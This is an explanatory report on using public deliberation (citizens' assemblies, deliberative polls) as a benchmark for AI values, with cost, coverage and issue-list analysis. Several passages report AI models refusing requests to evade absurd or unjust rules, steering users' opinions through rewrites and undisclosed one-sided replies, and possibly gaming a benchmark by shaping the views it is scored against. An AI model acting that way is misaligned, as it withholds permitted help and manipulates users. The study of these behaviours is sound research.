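# Judging AI values by public deliberation when only a few questions can be deliberated

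## What a deliberative benchmark is and what limits it

A deliberative benchmark is a set of judgments that representative groups of people reached after learning about a question and discussing it, used as a standard for judging an AI system's values. Political scientists and governments devised such group events decades ago to advise on public policy, but applying the results to AI is a recent idea. Konya, Turan and colleagues made an early case for it in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), arguing that powerful AI systems should take people's considered judgments as their target. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes "alignment assemblies" that organisers held with the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI to discuss what the public wants from AI. Most of what follows concerns two formats for these events, the citizens' assembly and the deliberative poll.

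### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lottery to mirror a population, which learns about a subject over several sessions and makes recommendations. Česnulaitytė's chapter *Models of representative deliberative processes* (OECD, 2020) describes the usual process. Organisers send thousands of invitations to a random part of the population, then hold a second draw among those who accept, adjusting for demographics. Members first hear from experts, interest groups and people affected by the subject, and they can ask for more witnesses. Trained facilitators then help them weigh options and trade-offs and draft recommendations. At the end, members vote, usually by majority, and publish a report, often with a minority report. The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 100 citizen members and took up five subjects, including abortion and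 climate change.

A deliberative poll surveys a representative sample of people before and after they deliberate. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, originated it in 1988, and Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the procedure. A random sample answers a questionnaire, receives balanced briefing materials and gathers for a weekend. Participants talk in small moderated groups and work out questions to put to competing experts and politicians, then answer the same questionnaire again. Participants don't have to agree, and the result is a table of numbers. Each statement they rate is called a proposal, and a group of proposals they discuss together is called a topic.

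A London poll from January 2010 provides an example of the entries in such a table. Support for a referendum on leaving the European Union fell from 60% of participants before deliberation to 45% afterwards, while support for lowering the voting age to 16 rose from 40% to 51%. The later figure in each pair is a deliberative verdict, the recorded judgment of such a group on one question after deliberation. The deliberative shift is the change in a group's average opinion on a proposal from before deliberation to after it, here −15 and +11 percentage points. The majority position changed on both proposals, so treating the first survey as the public's considered view would have given the wrong answer on each. Stanford University selected these results for display, so they are poor evidence of how often the majority position changes.

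| | Citizens' assembly | Deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of people | 90 | 226 |
| Average days of meetings | 18.8 | 1.6 |
| Average time from first meeting to last | 47 weeks | one continuous event |
| Output | Detailed joint recommendations | Ratings before and after |

The averages come from Česnulaitytė, who counted only events that a public authority had commissioned (six assemblies and fourteen polls). The names are also unreliable. Five events that their organisers had called citizens' assemblies were so short that the OECD classified them as citizens' juries, which average 34 people and about four days. Anyone who uses a verdict from "an assembly" should therefore check how many days it met before relying on the name.

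For a benchmark, the difference in output matters more than the difference in length. Recommendations can include conditions and reasons, but because they are prose, somebody has to interpret them before comparing them with an AI's answer. Ratings are easy to compare, but the organisers fixed the wording in advance, and participants who thought a question was badly put could not change it.

### Why deliberation and not an ordinary survey

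An ordinary survey is far cheaper, so deliberation is worth using only if it provides something that surveys lack. One long-standing argument for it is that conventional polls record what Stanford University calls the public's "surface impressions", because a single citizen has little reason to spend time on a question or face its trade-offs. Social scientists call this "rational ignorance".

A newer problem is that AI may already have shaped the opinions a survey collects, in which case the standard contains some of the influence it should detect. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) compared texts people had written with a language model's rewrites of them. GPT-5.6 Luna turned about 21% of texts against gun control into texts in favour of it, but reversed fewer than 1% of those in favour. It turned 11% of texts supporting the death penalty into opposing ones,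 and 1.6% of opposing texts into supporting ones. Readers of the rewrites would therefore see a different balance of opinion from the one the writers held. Evidence is mixed on whether AI also changes people's attitudes. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which opinionated writing assistants changed their users' views, often without the users noticing, but *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) points to work on ordinary, unsteered conversation in which the effect can be too small to detect. Nobody in this literature has shown how far AI has already moved the results of a national survey. The possibility is a reason to be cautious about surveys, but not nearly enough reason to discard them.

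Organisers can keep AI out of a deliberation by having people write the briefings, moderate the groups and answer the questions. Participants may still arrive with opinions shaped by AI, though they then have to defend them to others who disagree. It is easier to keep AI out of a weekend poll than an assembly that runs for most of a year, because assembly members go home between sessions.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives three further reasons for using deliberation as a standard. First, people who will never agree about taxes may still agree that a balanced discussion is a fair way to form a view about them, so no one has to say in advance which direction of change is good. Second, participants learn facts they lacked. Third, they change their minds mainly by recognising reasons, which respects their autonomy in a way that steering does not.

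The same authors concede that experts choose what goes into the briefing, and that no such choice is free of bias. They also concede that the ideal comes from Western liberal democracy, and that people in other traditions may not accept it as neutral. They add that an AI might move a user away from the poll's result by supplying a true and relevant fact that the poll missed. They conclude that large gaps between an AI and a poll should be investigated case by case, and they advise against training models to match the polls.

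A benchmark also needs a way to combine many judgments into one. Konya and colleagues define their target as the considered judgments of every human being but take no position on the right way to aggregate them. An average of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 can describe a population of moderates or two opposing groups of equal size, and an AI that answers "5" matches only the moderates. The safest course is to keep the whole distribution of ratings along with the average.

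### Checking positions and checking influence

An evaluator can use a benchmark to check an AI's positions by putting a proposal to the AI and comparing its position with the deliberators' verdict. The difficult part is determining the AI's position. Pradhan and colleagues made six models choose a side on 220 contested questions and then, in fresh conversations, had users bring the same questions to them as problems to think through. On public policy, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer both reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies to users. When forced to choose, Muse Glimmer took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4%. A benchmark would therefore put these two models far apart if it used forced choices but not if it used replies to users, so its builder has to decide which behaviour the standard applies to.

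A group's endorsement of a policy also doesn't necessarily mean that an AI should argue for it. Someone can accept a majority's judgment in favor of a tax reform and still think that a chatbot should stay neutral. Some groups have deliberated directly on how chatbots should behave. One proposal in the 2023 Meta Community Forum, a deliberative poll with 393 US participants, was that chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default. A benchmark can contain verdicts on the issues, on how an AI should handle them, or on both, but it should label each verdict by type.

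A benchmark can also check how an AI changes its users' opinions. The evaluator surveys users before and after a conversation with the AI and compares the change with the deliberative shift on the same proposal. Hewitt and colleagues did this with 4,088 Americans, six models and 65 proposals, and found that the models tended to move people the way earlier deliberative polls had.

Suppose a deliberating sample goes from 4.0 to 5.5 on a proposal. An AI that rates the proposal 5.5 matches the sample's verdict. But if its users go from 4.0 to 8.0 after talking to it, it has pushed them much further than deliberation pushed the sample, and checking only the AI's own rating would miss this. An AI that never states a view can also fail a check of its influence. That check requires ratings from before the deliberation, which deliberative polls routinely collect. An assembly has them only if its organisers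 surveyed the members at the start.

### Positions that nobody asked for

Most of the values an AI expresses come out in replies to requests that never mention opinions.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put ten dilemmas to three models on behalf of users from ten countries. In one, someone with a job offer abroad has ageing parents who need regular support, and asks what to do. The advice across all ten dilemmas was on average 0.76 points more individualist, on a scale from 1 to 5, than survey answers from the same countries, and the dilemma about the parents was one of eight with a clear lean in that direction. The study is small, and the two AI judges that scored the advice agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.575). For the dilemma about the parents, the advice was compared with answers to a survey item on obedience, which is only loosely related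 to whether to take the job. The views of a group that had deliberated on the dilemma itself would be a far better comparison. Values also show in what a reply leaves out. *One Question, Four Voices* (Ni, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to 85 questions from people caring for relatives with dementia. The AI replies kept closely to advice, while fellow carers also wrote about grief and stress, legal and money problems, and daily care.

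If someone else asks what basic income is and whether it would work, the reply can be accurate, mention both sides and still lean toward one. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) asked eight models neutral questions on 28 contested topics and checked the replies against a list of arguments that a professional debater had written for each side. They measured which arguments a reply asserted, which remained when the reply had to be short, and how many words each received. By all three measures, every model leaned left on economic topics and libertarian on social ones. Some selection is unavoidable, since no model asserted more than 58.4% of the listed arguments even with a limit of 1,000 words. Equal space for both sides is also a debatable ideal, because one side may have the better arguments. A deliberative poll offers a different comparison. In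 2019, the 523 participants of America in One Room, a national US poll, rated a proposal to pay every adult $1,000 a month.

In the last case, the user wants help getting round a rule that looks absurd, and the AI sides with the rule by declining. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) states that refusals "embed moral and ethical judgments". In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) tested 18 model configurations with requests to evade rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that allowed for justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of the time, often after acknowledging the reasons against the rule. Pattison and Manuali call this a failure of moral reasoning. That conclusion depends on their own view of which rules deserve obedience, and a representative group could deliberate on that kind of question.

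Users can rarely correct for any of this because they do not know it is happening. In experiments by Pradhan and colleagues, replies were one-sidedly critical of the user's position 46% of the time when the model's own choice differed from the user's, and 16% when the two agreed. Of the critical replies, 85% did not disclose that the model had a view.

### Cost, ageing and coverage

The cost per verdict is the full cost of an event divided by the number of verdicts it produces. Involve's *How much does a citizens’ assembly cost?* puts the cost of an assembly at £150,000 to £750,000. An assembly settles a handful of subjects, while participants in a poll can rate dozens of proposals. Polls therefore seem cheap per verdict, but this somewhat overstates their advantage, because an evaluator would learn less about an AI's values from eight proposals about alternative energy, rated by the same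 people on the same weekend, than from verdicts on eight unrelated subjects.

Verdicts also go out of date when new facts or a change in public attitudes would lead a fresh group, deliberating on the same question, to a substantially different judgment. Hewitt and colleagues left immigration out of their benchmark because the relevant information had changed within a few years of the last poll, and they expect many of their remaining proposals to need new polls soon. A new version of an AI system needs a new comparison with the verdict, but it doesn't make the verdict out of date. In Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, for example, Opus 4.6 leaned towards deference and brevity, and Opus 4.7 towards caution and depth. Repeating the comparison takes little work compared with repeating the deliberation.

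Coverage is the share of the issue list for which the benchmark gives an answer, and the issue list is the full list of value-laden questions from which a builder draws those to be deliberated. One can take the share by count or by weight:

coverage by count = (issues with an answer) ÷ (issues on the list)

coverage by weight = (total weight of issues with an answer) ÷ (total weight of the list)

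An issue could be weighted by how often users raise it, or by how much harm a bad answer could do. With a list of 2,000 questions, 65 verdicts cover 3.25% of the questions by count. Coverage weighted by frequency of use could well be lower, since the organisers of these events mostly choose public policy topics and users mostly ask about other things. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of sampled conversations sought personal guidance, three quarters of it on health, careers, relationships and money. None of the 12 topics in *DeliberationBench* concerns health care, careers or relationships.

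Estimates of how common such requests are vary widely. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) counted only 92 requests for advice among 10,000 opening messages from another collection of chats, and found a conflict of values in a quarter of them. Anthropic's *Values in the wild* used a broader category, which included help with drafting an apology, and found that 44% of 700,000 conversations were subjective enough to analyse for values.

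Because verdicts go out of date, a benchmark can keep only a limited number current, however long the programme runs. If a builder spends B a year, and each verdict costs c and stays current for T years, the benchmark can hold at most B × T ÷ c current verdicts. With invented figures of £500,000 a year, £25,000 a verdict and a life of four years, that is 80 verdicts, or 4% of a list of 2,000 questions. Doubling the budget would raise the share to 8%.

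### Making a few verdicts go further

Builders can get more out of a small number of verdicts in three ways. The first is to draw some issues at random from the issue list, hold deliberations on those, and use the results to estimate how often an AI agrees with considered public opinion across the whole list. A modest sample can give quite a good estimate of this overall score, but the builder still has no verdict on any issue outside the sample.

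Reasoning from principles does give such answers. For example, a group might agree that an AI advising on family duties should set out the case for each option before recommending one. An evaluator could then apply this principle to the job abroad, a quarrel over an inheritance and many other cases. But the group might have rejected an application if they had seen it.

A builder can also use a proxy, which is a cheaper measurement, such as a survey or a model's prediction, that stands in for a deliberative verdict. Proxies can cover an entire issue list, but they can be badly wrong, as the first survey in London was about the referendum. Calibration means correcting a proxy by comparing it with real verdicts on issues where both exist. If surveys overstate considered support for a certain kind of proposal by ten points on average, the builder can subtract ten points where no verdict exists,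 assuming the new issues resemble the old ones. Testing that assumption requires held-out verdicts, which are real verdicts used only to test a method, not to fit it. Each held-out verdict leaves one fewer for making the correction, which is a difficult trade-off when the builder has only a few dozen.

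## Working out what a deliberative verdict costs in money and months

How hard it is to spare verdicts for testing depends on the price of one more.

### What the money pays for

A small local assembly is the easiest event to price, because Involve's *Frequently asked questions* itemises the budget for one with about 50 people and 32 hours of meetings. The items total £66,000 to £107,500.

| Part of the budget | Cost | Grows mainly with |
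|---|---|---|
| Recruitment by lottery, payments, travel | £20,000–£30,000 | People, and days for the payments |
| Facilitators and support staff | £20,000–£30,000 | People and days |
| Venue, catering, accessibility | £7,500–£15,000 | People and days |
| Design, research, briefing materials | £15,000–£25,000 | Topics, above a fixed minimum |
| Expenses of experts and advisers | £500–£1,500 | Topics |
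| Final report, contact with participants | £3,000–£6,000 | Mostly fixed |

Involve names the number of members and the length of the process as the main things that move the total. The first three rows, which depend on both, make up about 70% of it. Topics matter too, since each needs its own briefing and its own experts. As a rough formula:

cost of an event = fixed costs + people × (recruitment + days × daily cost per person) + topics × briefing cost

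Adding a topic means adding days. Paying 50 people about £75 a day for four days costs £15,000, leaving £5,000 to £15,000 of the first row for invitations, selection and travel. An organiser who kept the same people for a second topic of equal depth would save at most those remaining costs and some of the design work, and would have to pay for everything else again.

The budget doesn't include evaluation, and a benchmark needs more evaluation than a council does. Besides questionnaires before and after the event, a benchmark needs a control group that answers both without deliberating, which helps separate the effect of the event from the effect of that month's news. Governments have mostly done less. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė analysed events up to 2019 for the OECD and found that only 7% had an independent evaluation.

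### Whether assemblies cost millions and take months

Only the longest citizens' assemblies cost millions, although people often object to assemblies in general for their cost and the months they take. Česnulaitytė, in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, puts the average cost of an assembly at about €1.82 million and that of a citizens' jury at €66,579. The average for assemblies is high in good part because the OECD defines them narrowly and counts the shorter ones as juries.

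Recent local assemblies in North America cost less than a third as much. *Dollars for Democracy* (2025), by the US think tank New America, reports several budgets. Residents of Snohomish County in Washington state met in spring 2026 to advise on the county's use of AI. The details of that assembly come from *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), by the local radio station KNKX, and *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, by the German campaign group Mehr Demokratie. The last row of the table is the US part of the 2023 Meta Community Forum on chatbots, an online poll that Chang, Ciesla and colleagues describe in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024).

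| Event | Budget | People | Meetings | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local assembly, indicative | £66,000–£107,500 | about 50 | 32 hours | One issue |
| Fort Collins, Colorado | $150,000 from the city, nearly $500,000 in all | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Petaluma, California | $450,000 | not stated | Five weekends | One land-use dispute |
| Victoria and Saanich, Canada | CAD 750,000 (about $550,000) | not stated | not stated | Whether two municipalities should merge |
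| Snohomish County | $14,500 in payments, total not stated | 29 | About 40 hours, three weekends | One subject, 35 recommendations |
| Citizens' jury, OECD average | €66,579 | 34 | 4.1 days over 5 weeks | Nearly always one |
| Citizens' assembly, OECD average | €1.82 million | 90 | 18.8 days over 47 weeks | Varies (five in Ireland, 2016–18) |
| Online poll on chatbots, US part, 2023 | not stated | 393 | One weekend | 38 proposals |

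The city of Fort Collins paid $150,000 for its event, but private money, help from non-profits and volunteered staff time brought the event's value to nearly half a million dollars. A builder who budgeted only $150,000 for a similar event, without similar support, would be short by about two thirds.

Involve's general range for an assembly, £150,000 to £750,000, is also entirely above its local budget. The range allows for groups of up to 250 people and for publicity and follow-up, which the local budget leaves out. So £66,000 is best read as a minimum for one issue in one town. A benchmark whose verdicts have to withstand hostile scrutiny would more likely cost a few hundred thousand pounds, which is still less than "millions".

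The second half of the objection, about time, holds up better, and it also applies to polls. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that the average event took 3.7 full days of meetings spread over 6.6 weeks. Before the first meeting, organisers spent at least 12 weeks on preparation in 48% of cases and at least five weeks in 98%. Recruitment took three to eight weeks in most cases, although it can run alongside the preparation. Twelve weeks of preparation and 6.6 weeks of meetings add up to more than four months before the write-up. A poll held over a single weekend avoids the 6.6 weeks of meetings but still needs the preparation. Involve's standard for a citizens' assembly also limits how far the meetings can be shortened, since it calls for at least 30 hours and preferably 45.

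Reporting can take longer than everything else. Participants in the 2023 poll deliberated on 28 and 29 October, and the results came out the following April. Participants in the next poll deliberated in October 2024, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) came out in April. The method doesn't require this delay, since the ratings exist as soon as the second questionnaire closes. A builder who writes the analysis code in advance could have the averages within days and study participants' reasons later.

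### What the deliberations on AI covered

Meta runs its Community Forums with James Fishkin's lab at Stanford. The series began in 2022 with a pilot on climate misinformation. Later forums on AI have covered how chatbots should behave (2023), how AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, should behave (2024), and what AI glasses should record and who should set the rules for them (2025).

Two other deliberations took place in autumn 2025. The first was an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, in which Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* both summarise it. Participants favoured agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks. They were wary of agents in medicine and finance, but became more open to them if the user had to approve the final step. Stanford Deliberative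 Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the second, a poll on the proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which regulates algorithms that help make decisions about people in areas such as work, housing and health care.

| Deliberation | People | Where | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta forum on chatbots, October 2023 | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 38 |
| Meta forum on AI agents, October 2024 | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 19 |
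| Meta forum on AI wearables, November 2025 | 550 | India, US | 27 in the US results |
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | 503 | India, US | not stated |
| National Deliberation on AI Policies, October 2025 | 254 | US (202), Colorado (52) | not stated |

The figure of 19 comes from Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. The figure of 27 is the number of proposals with published ratings in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report on the wearables forum. That report also has six ratings of how useful the glasses would be, but these are predictions more than judgments of value.

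The large totals overstate what each event adds to a benchmark for one country. Chang and colleagues treat the 2023 forum as four separate deliberations, because each country had its own sample. The forum produced 38 verdicts for Americans from 393 people, and the other 1,152 participants did not make those verdicts more precise. Turnout is also hard to budget for. The organisers planned for 200 people a country and got nearly twice as many, which improves precision but raises the cost if every extra participant has to be paid.

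Deliberative polls look like the cheapest format for a benchmark, but they have no published price. Meta's list of its forums gives dates, countries and sample sizes but no costs. The report on the wearables forum and the summaries of the two other events from 2025 don't give costs either, and the OECD has no cost data for deliberative polls.

### Cost per topic and cost per proposal

Involve's rates give a rough price for the US section of the 2023 forum, which involved 393 people over two days. Payments to participants would come to about £59,000. The event was online and software moderated the small groups, so it needed no venue or small-group facilitators. Hewitt and colleagues later used 34 of the forum's proposals, sorted into six topics. Preparation would cost as little as £15,000 if one briefing served the whole event, but could reach £150,000 if each topic needed as much work as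 an assembly's single issue. With experts' expenses and a report, the total is between £77,000 and £224,000, excluding the recruitment survey, the control group and the software.

| | Local assembly | Online poll (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole event | £66,000–£107,500 | £77,000–£224,000 |
| Per topic | £66,000–£107,500 (one topic) | £13,000–£37,000 (six topics) |
| Per proposal | £1,900–£3,100 (if 35 recommendations) | £2,300–£6,600 (34 proposals) |

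Per topic, the poll costs between an eighth and half as much as the assembly. But if recruitment, controls and software doubled the higher estimate of the poll's cost, it would come to about £75,000 a topic, which is within the assembly's range. Some of the saving also comes from deliberating less. Even if both days of the poll's weekend ran to eight hours, each topic got less than three hours, compared with 32 for the assembly's one issue.

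Per proposal, the poll looks 10 to 47 times cheaper than the assembly if the assembly counts as producing one verdict. But the proposals in a topic share a briefing, a discussion and a panel of experts, so the organisers pay for the expensive part once, and each extra proposal adds little more than the time needed to discuss and rate it. A slanted briefing would also distort all of them together. If the assembly's recommendations count separately, and it passes 35 as the one in Snohomish did, its price per proposal falls to about the same as the poll's.

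The wearables forum shows how easily the number of proposals can grow. Its 27 proposals consist of nine statements, most of them repeated for different settings. Eight ask about a future in which AI glasses are common, and support for each after deliberation was within six percentage points of support for the matching present-day proposal. These eight added little information, though they also added little to the cost. Other repeats were well worth including. 68% of participants agreed that people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public, compared with 84% for private settings and only 49% for work and school. How closely answers within a topic move together is something to consider when choosing the issues, but the price list should already account for it.

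Cost per topic is the better measure, though dividing the same material into more topics lowers it. Chang and colleagues group the 38 proposals of the 2023 forum under twelve questions, while Hewitt and colleagues have six topics, so the cost per topic is half as much on the longer list. A sensible rule is to count whatever participants discussed with one briefing in one session as one topic, and to publish the total cost and hours next to the result.

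### Ways to cut the price

The cheapest way to get a verdict is to use one that somebody else has paid for. Hewitt and colleagues built their benchmark from polls that had already taken place, so the deliberations cost them nothing, but they gave up the choice of issues. Half of their twelve topics concern chatbots because Meta had wanted to know about them.

Holding a new event online saves the cost of the venue, catering and travel. Involve's local rates for venue and catering work out at £37.50 to £75 per person per day, or £29,000 to £59,000 for the US part of the 2023 forum. Meeting online makes it harder to include people without a good connection or a quiet room. Meta provides equipment, internet access and childcare to participants who need them, which uses up some of the saving.

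Online events also tend to recruit from online survey panels, whose members have signed up to answer questions. For the 2023 forum, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people across the four countries, of whom 9.4% eventually deliberated. YouGov then weighted the results to match each population on characteristics such as age, gender and education. This weighting can't correct for differences in opinion between people who join panels and people with the same characteristics who don't. Postal lotteries have a similar weakness because most people ignore the letter, but they start with everyone who has an address.

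Paying participants less is a poor way to save money, because payment brings in young people and people on low incomes, according to evidence cited by Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė. They also report that about 43% of the events with data on payment paid nothing. Boulder, Colorado, pays each member of its assembly $1,000 but saved money by training its own staff and getting help with research and facilitation from local universities, New America reports.

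Halving the local assembly to 25 people would save at most about a third of the budget, because only 70% of the budget depends on people and days. The margin of error on a proposal with 50% support would grow from about 14 percentage points either way to about 20. The US sample of 319 in the wearables forum has a margin of 5.5 points. These figures assume simple random samples, and the real margins are wider because people who talk in the same small group influence one another. In Snohomish, where a recommendation needed 80% support to pass, one on using AI as a tool for employees and not as a replacement for whole departments got 79%. If all 29 members voted, it failed by a single vote. A benchmark should record the level of support, 79%, rather than the failure to pass.

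Covering more topics per event would spread the cost of recruitment, but few organisers have tried it outside polls. Česnulaitytė found that twelve of 282 events addressed more than one policy question. The obstacle is time. The Snohomish assembly had around 40 hours for one subject, yet a few members felt that the facilitators had dismissed the environmental effects of data centres. They wrote their own recommendations outside the sessions, and the facilitators eventually accepted these as an appendix.

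Automated moderation probably saves the most money. The forums' small groups have eight to ten members, so the 393 Americans in 2023 would have needed between 40 and 50 human moderators. Involve's figure for facilitators and support staff is £100 to £150 per participant per day, which would be £79,000 to £118,000 for that event, enough to double the lower estimate above. Stanford's platform replaces these moderators. It manages the queue of speakers, prompts people who have been quiet, steps in when someone is uncivil, moves the group through the proposals and helps it draft questions for the experts.

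### Whether AI assistance defeats the purpose

One of the main reasons for using deliberation as a standard is that organisers can keep AI out of it. The cheapest way to run a poll seems to undermine that reason, because it uses the Stanford lab's platform, which the lab describes as AI-assisted and Meta calls "AI-moderated".

How serious this is depends on what the software does. A program that shares out speaking time has little opportunity to argue for anything, although the timing of its interruptions could favour one side. In the wearables forum, more than 90% of the Americans agreed that the platform gave everyone the opportunity to take part, but 20% also agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. There was no comparison group with human moderators, who might have drawn the same complaint, so it is unclear whether 20% is high.

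Software that supplies content is a bigger worry. Before the wearables forum, 56.5% of the US participants used a chatbot that answered questions about the briefing materials. The lab had restricted it to those materials to keep out outside claims, but it could still stress some arguments in the briefing over others. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, raises the related concern that personalised information may leave people in the same discussion working from different facts. If the chatbot runs on a model that the benchmark will later judge, the model could also score well by agreeing with opinions it helped to form.

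Weinberg also warns that automated summaries tend to lose uncommon views and make people sound more united than they were, and that no established standard exists for certifying such tools. This matters more for assemblies than for polls, because a poll's ratings need no summary, while an assembly that used AI to merge members' drafts might vote on wording that had already lost a minority's point. Weinberg proposes that public bodies reject any tool that preserves dissenting contributions less well than human summarisers do.

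AI can also replace the participants. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Prabhu (2026) tested AI agents that deliberate on behalf of individual people, with 746 participants. Most would have preferred to take part themselves, though they liked the agents better than giving their input to a single AI model. Agents told to be more verbose or less cooperative had more influence. Prabhu recommends using the method to amplify human input, not to replace it. In a benchmark, the output of such agents is a proxy for human deliberation, even if each agent represents its person carefully.

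Organisers may be unable to keep an online event entirely free of AI. In the 2023 forum, the share of US participants who had ever used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5% in the first survey to 71.3% in the second. Some evidently tried one for the first time during the forum, which is natural when chatbots are the subject. Organisers also cannot see what else is open on a participant's screen. Meeting in person for a single weekend gives them far more control but adds venue and travel costs.

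The most reasonable compromise is to have software keep time and manage the queue, have people write the briefings and answer the questions, and test the software's influence. For the test, an organiser could randomly assign a quarter of the groups to human moderators and compare their deliberative shifts with those of the other groups. This would cost roughly £20,000 to £30,000 for a 393-person event at Involve's rates. The comparison could detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more on any one proposal, but it could detect a smaller lean if it were consistent across several topics.

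## Listing the issues and choosing which to deliberate on

Deliberation costs £13,000 or more per topic, so a builder can afford only a small part of any long list of questions, and the choice of topics matters a great deal. To choose a representative set, the builder needs a list of value-laden questions to compare it with, just as a sample of people can be compared with a census. Until somebody writes that list, nobody can say whether 65 proposals about taxes, energy, voting and chatbots contain too much of one subject or too little of another.

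An AI's score also depends on which questions are on the list. An AI agrees with a verdict if its position is on the same side as the deliberators' majority. Suppose an AI agrees on 90% of policy questions and 60% of questions about personal life. Its true score is then 87% on a list that is nine tenths policy and one tenth personal life, and 63% on a list with those proportions reversed.

### Where a list can come from

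Public controversies are the easiest source of issues. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) took sections of English Wikipedia with headings such as "Criticism" and "Scandals", then used a language model to discard those without a real dispute and write two opposing prompts from each of the rest. This produced 114,745 pairs, about 25% on politics and 12% on social and cultural issues. Many of the issues are too minor to deliberate on. The model also rated each issue's relevance to society from 1 to 5, and 46% got a 3 while fewer than 1% got a 5. Issues rated 3 include the quality of film remasters and a tax exemption for the Indian Grand Prix.

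*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) uses a shorter list of 107 US debates from ProCon, a website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. It defines an issue as a question with two possible answers, where the choice is a matter of opinion. Editors had already judged each debate worth having and collected arguments on both sides, which would save a builder some of the work of preparing a briefing. But the list includes at least one minor question, whether golf is a sport, and the definition excludes questions with three or four reasonable answers.

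Language models can also write the questions. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, started from the 3,307 values that Anthropic had found in its AI's replies. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values, had three models write requests in which the two conflict, and added versions in which the user already leans one way. This produced over 410,000 requests. In one, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will cut IT costs by half, with no caveats. That is a realistic test of honesty, though no encyclopedia would list it as a controversy. The method's weakness is that the pairs are random, so they don't reflect how often two values really conflict. The three models also favoured different subjects, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so the list depends on which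 models write the requests.

Other question banks are smaller and cover only politics. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues generated 2,000 questions on 25 US topics in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. OpenAI has a similar set.

A list can instead start from what users type. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) collected 1.77 million opening messages from five sets of real chats. Dropping non-English messages and obviously irrelevant ones, such as those about coding, left 408,100. GPT-4 classed 32,100 of these as political, and clustering software put 19,600 of them into 396 groups of at least 15 messages. Removing groups that were spam, very toxic or merely a type of task left 212 issues. Rare issues disappeared because about 12,500 political messages fell into no group.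 The toxic groups are hard to turn into neutral questions, but removing them loses evidence of an AI's values, which show in how it answers such messages. The political filter also removed private dilemmas, because it kept only matters of public concern.

Personal advice is the largest gap in every one of these lists except the model-written requests. Anthropic's study of personal guidance sorted about 38,000 conversations into nine domains. Health and wellness made up 27%, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%, and the rest included parenting, legal problems and spirituality. A builder can use these figures to decide what share of the list each domain should get, but not which questions to include, because the conversations are private. Advice forums can supply the questions. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) studies everyday dilemmas on Reddit and cites earlier research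 in which the values at stake varied between communities, so a builder should use several forums.

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, came closest to compiling the list of questions a benchmark needs. They pooled questions from public chat logs and research datasets, then used a language model to keep those that depend on a value judgment and that people actually face. The remaining questions cover 15 topics and more than 100 subtopics, including family, work and personal relationships. They also required answers to differ between cultures, which suits their study but excludes dilemmas that people everywhere see similarly.

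| Source | Size | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 114,745 pairs of prompts | Personal advice; many trivial disputes |
| Triedman and Shmatikov | 107 debates | Personal advice; other countries |
| Zhang and colleagues | Over 410,000 requests | No link to how often a conflict arises |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 2,000 questions on 25 topics | Everything except US politics |
| Röttger and colleagues | 212 issues | Personal advice; rare issues; other languages |
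| Anthropic, values in conversations | 3,307 values | No questions to vote on |
| Anthropic, personal guidance | Nine domains | No questions; one company's users |
| Yao and colleagues | 15 topics, over 100 subtopics | Dilemmas that cultures treat alike |

No single source is good enough, so a sensible builder would use studies of real use to decide how large each domain should be, then fill it with questions from whichever source covers it best. Public chat logs are a poor guide to the sizes. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) warns that they over-represent casual use, which may partly explain why *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* found so few requests for advice in one such log.

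### How finely to divide the list

The number of issues on a list depends on how finely its author divides them. Anthropic grouped its 3,307 values into 266 clusters, then 26, then five. One verdict would cover 20% of a five-entry list and 0.03% of a 3,307-entry list, though it would contain the same information. A coverage figure therefore needs to come with the list, or at least a few typical entries.

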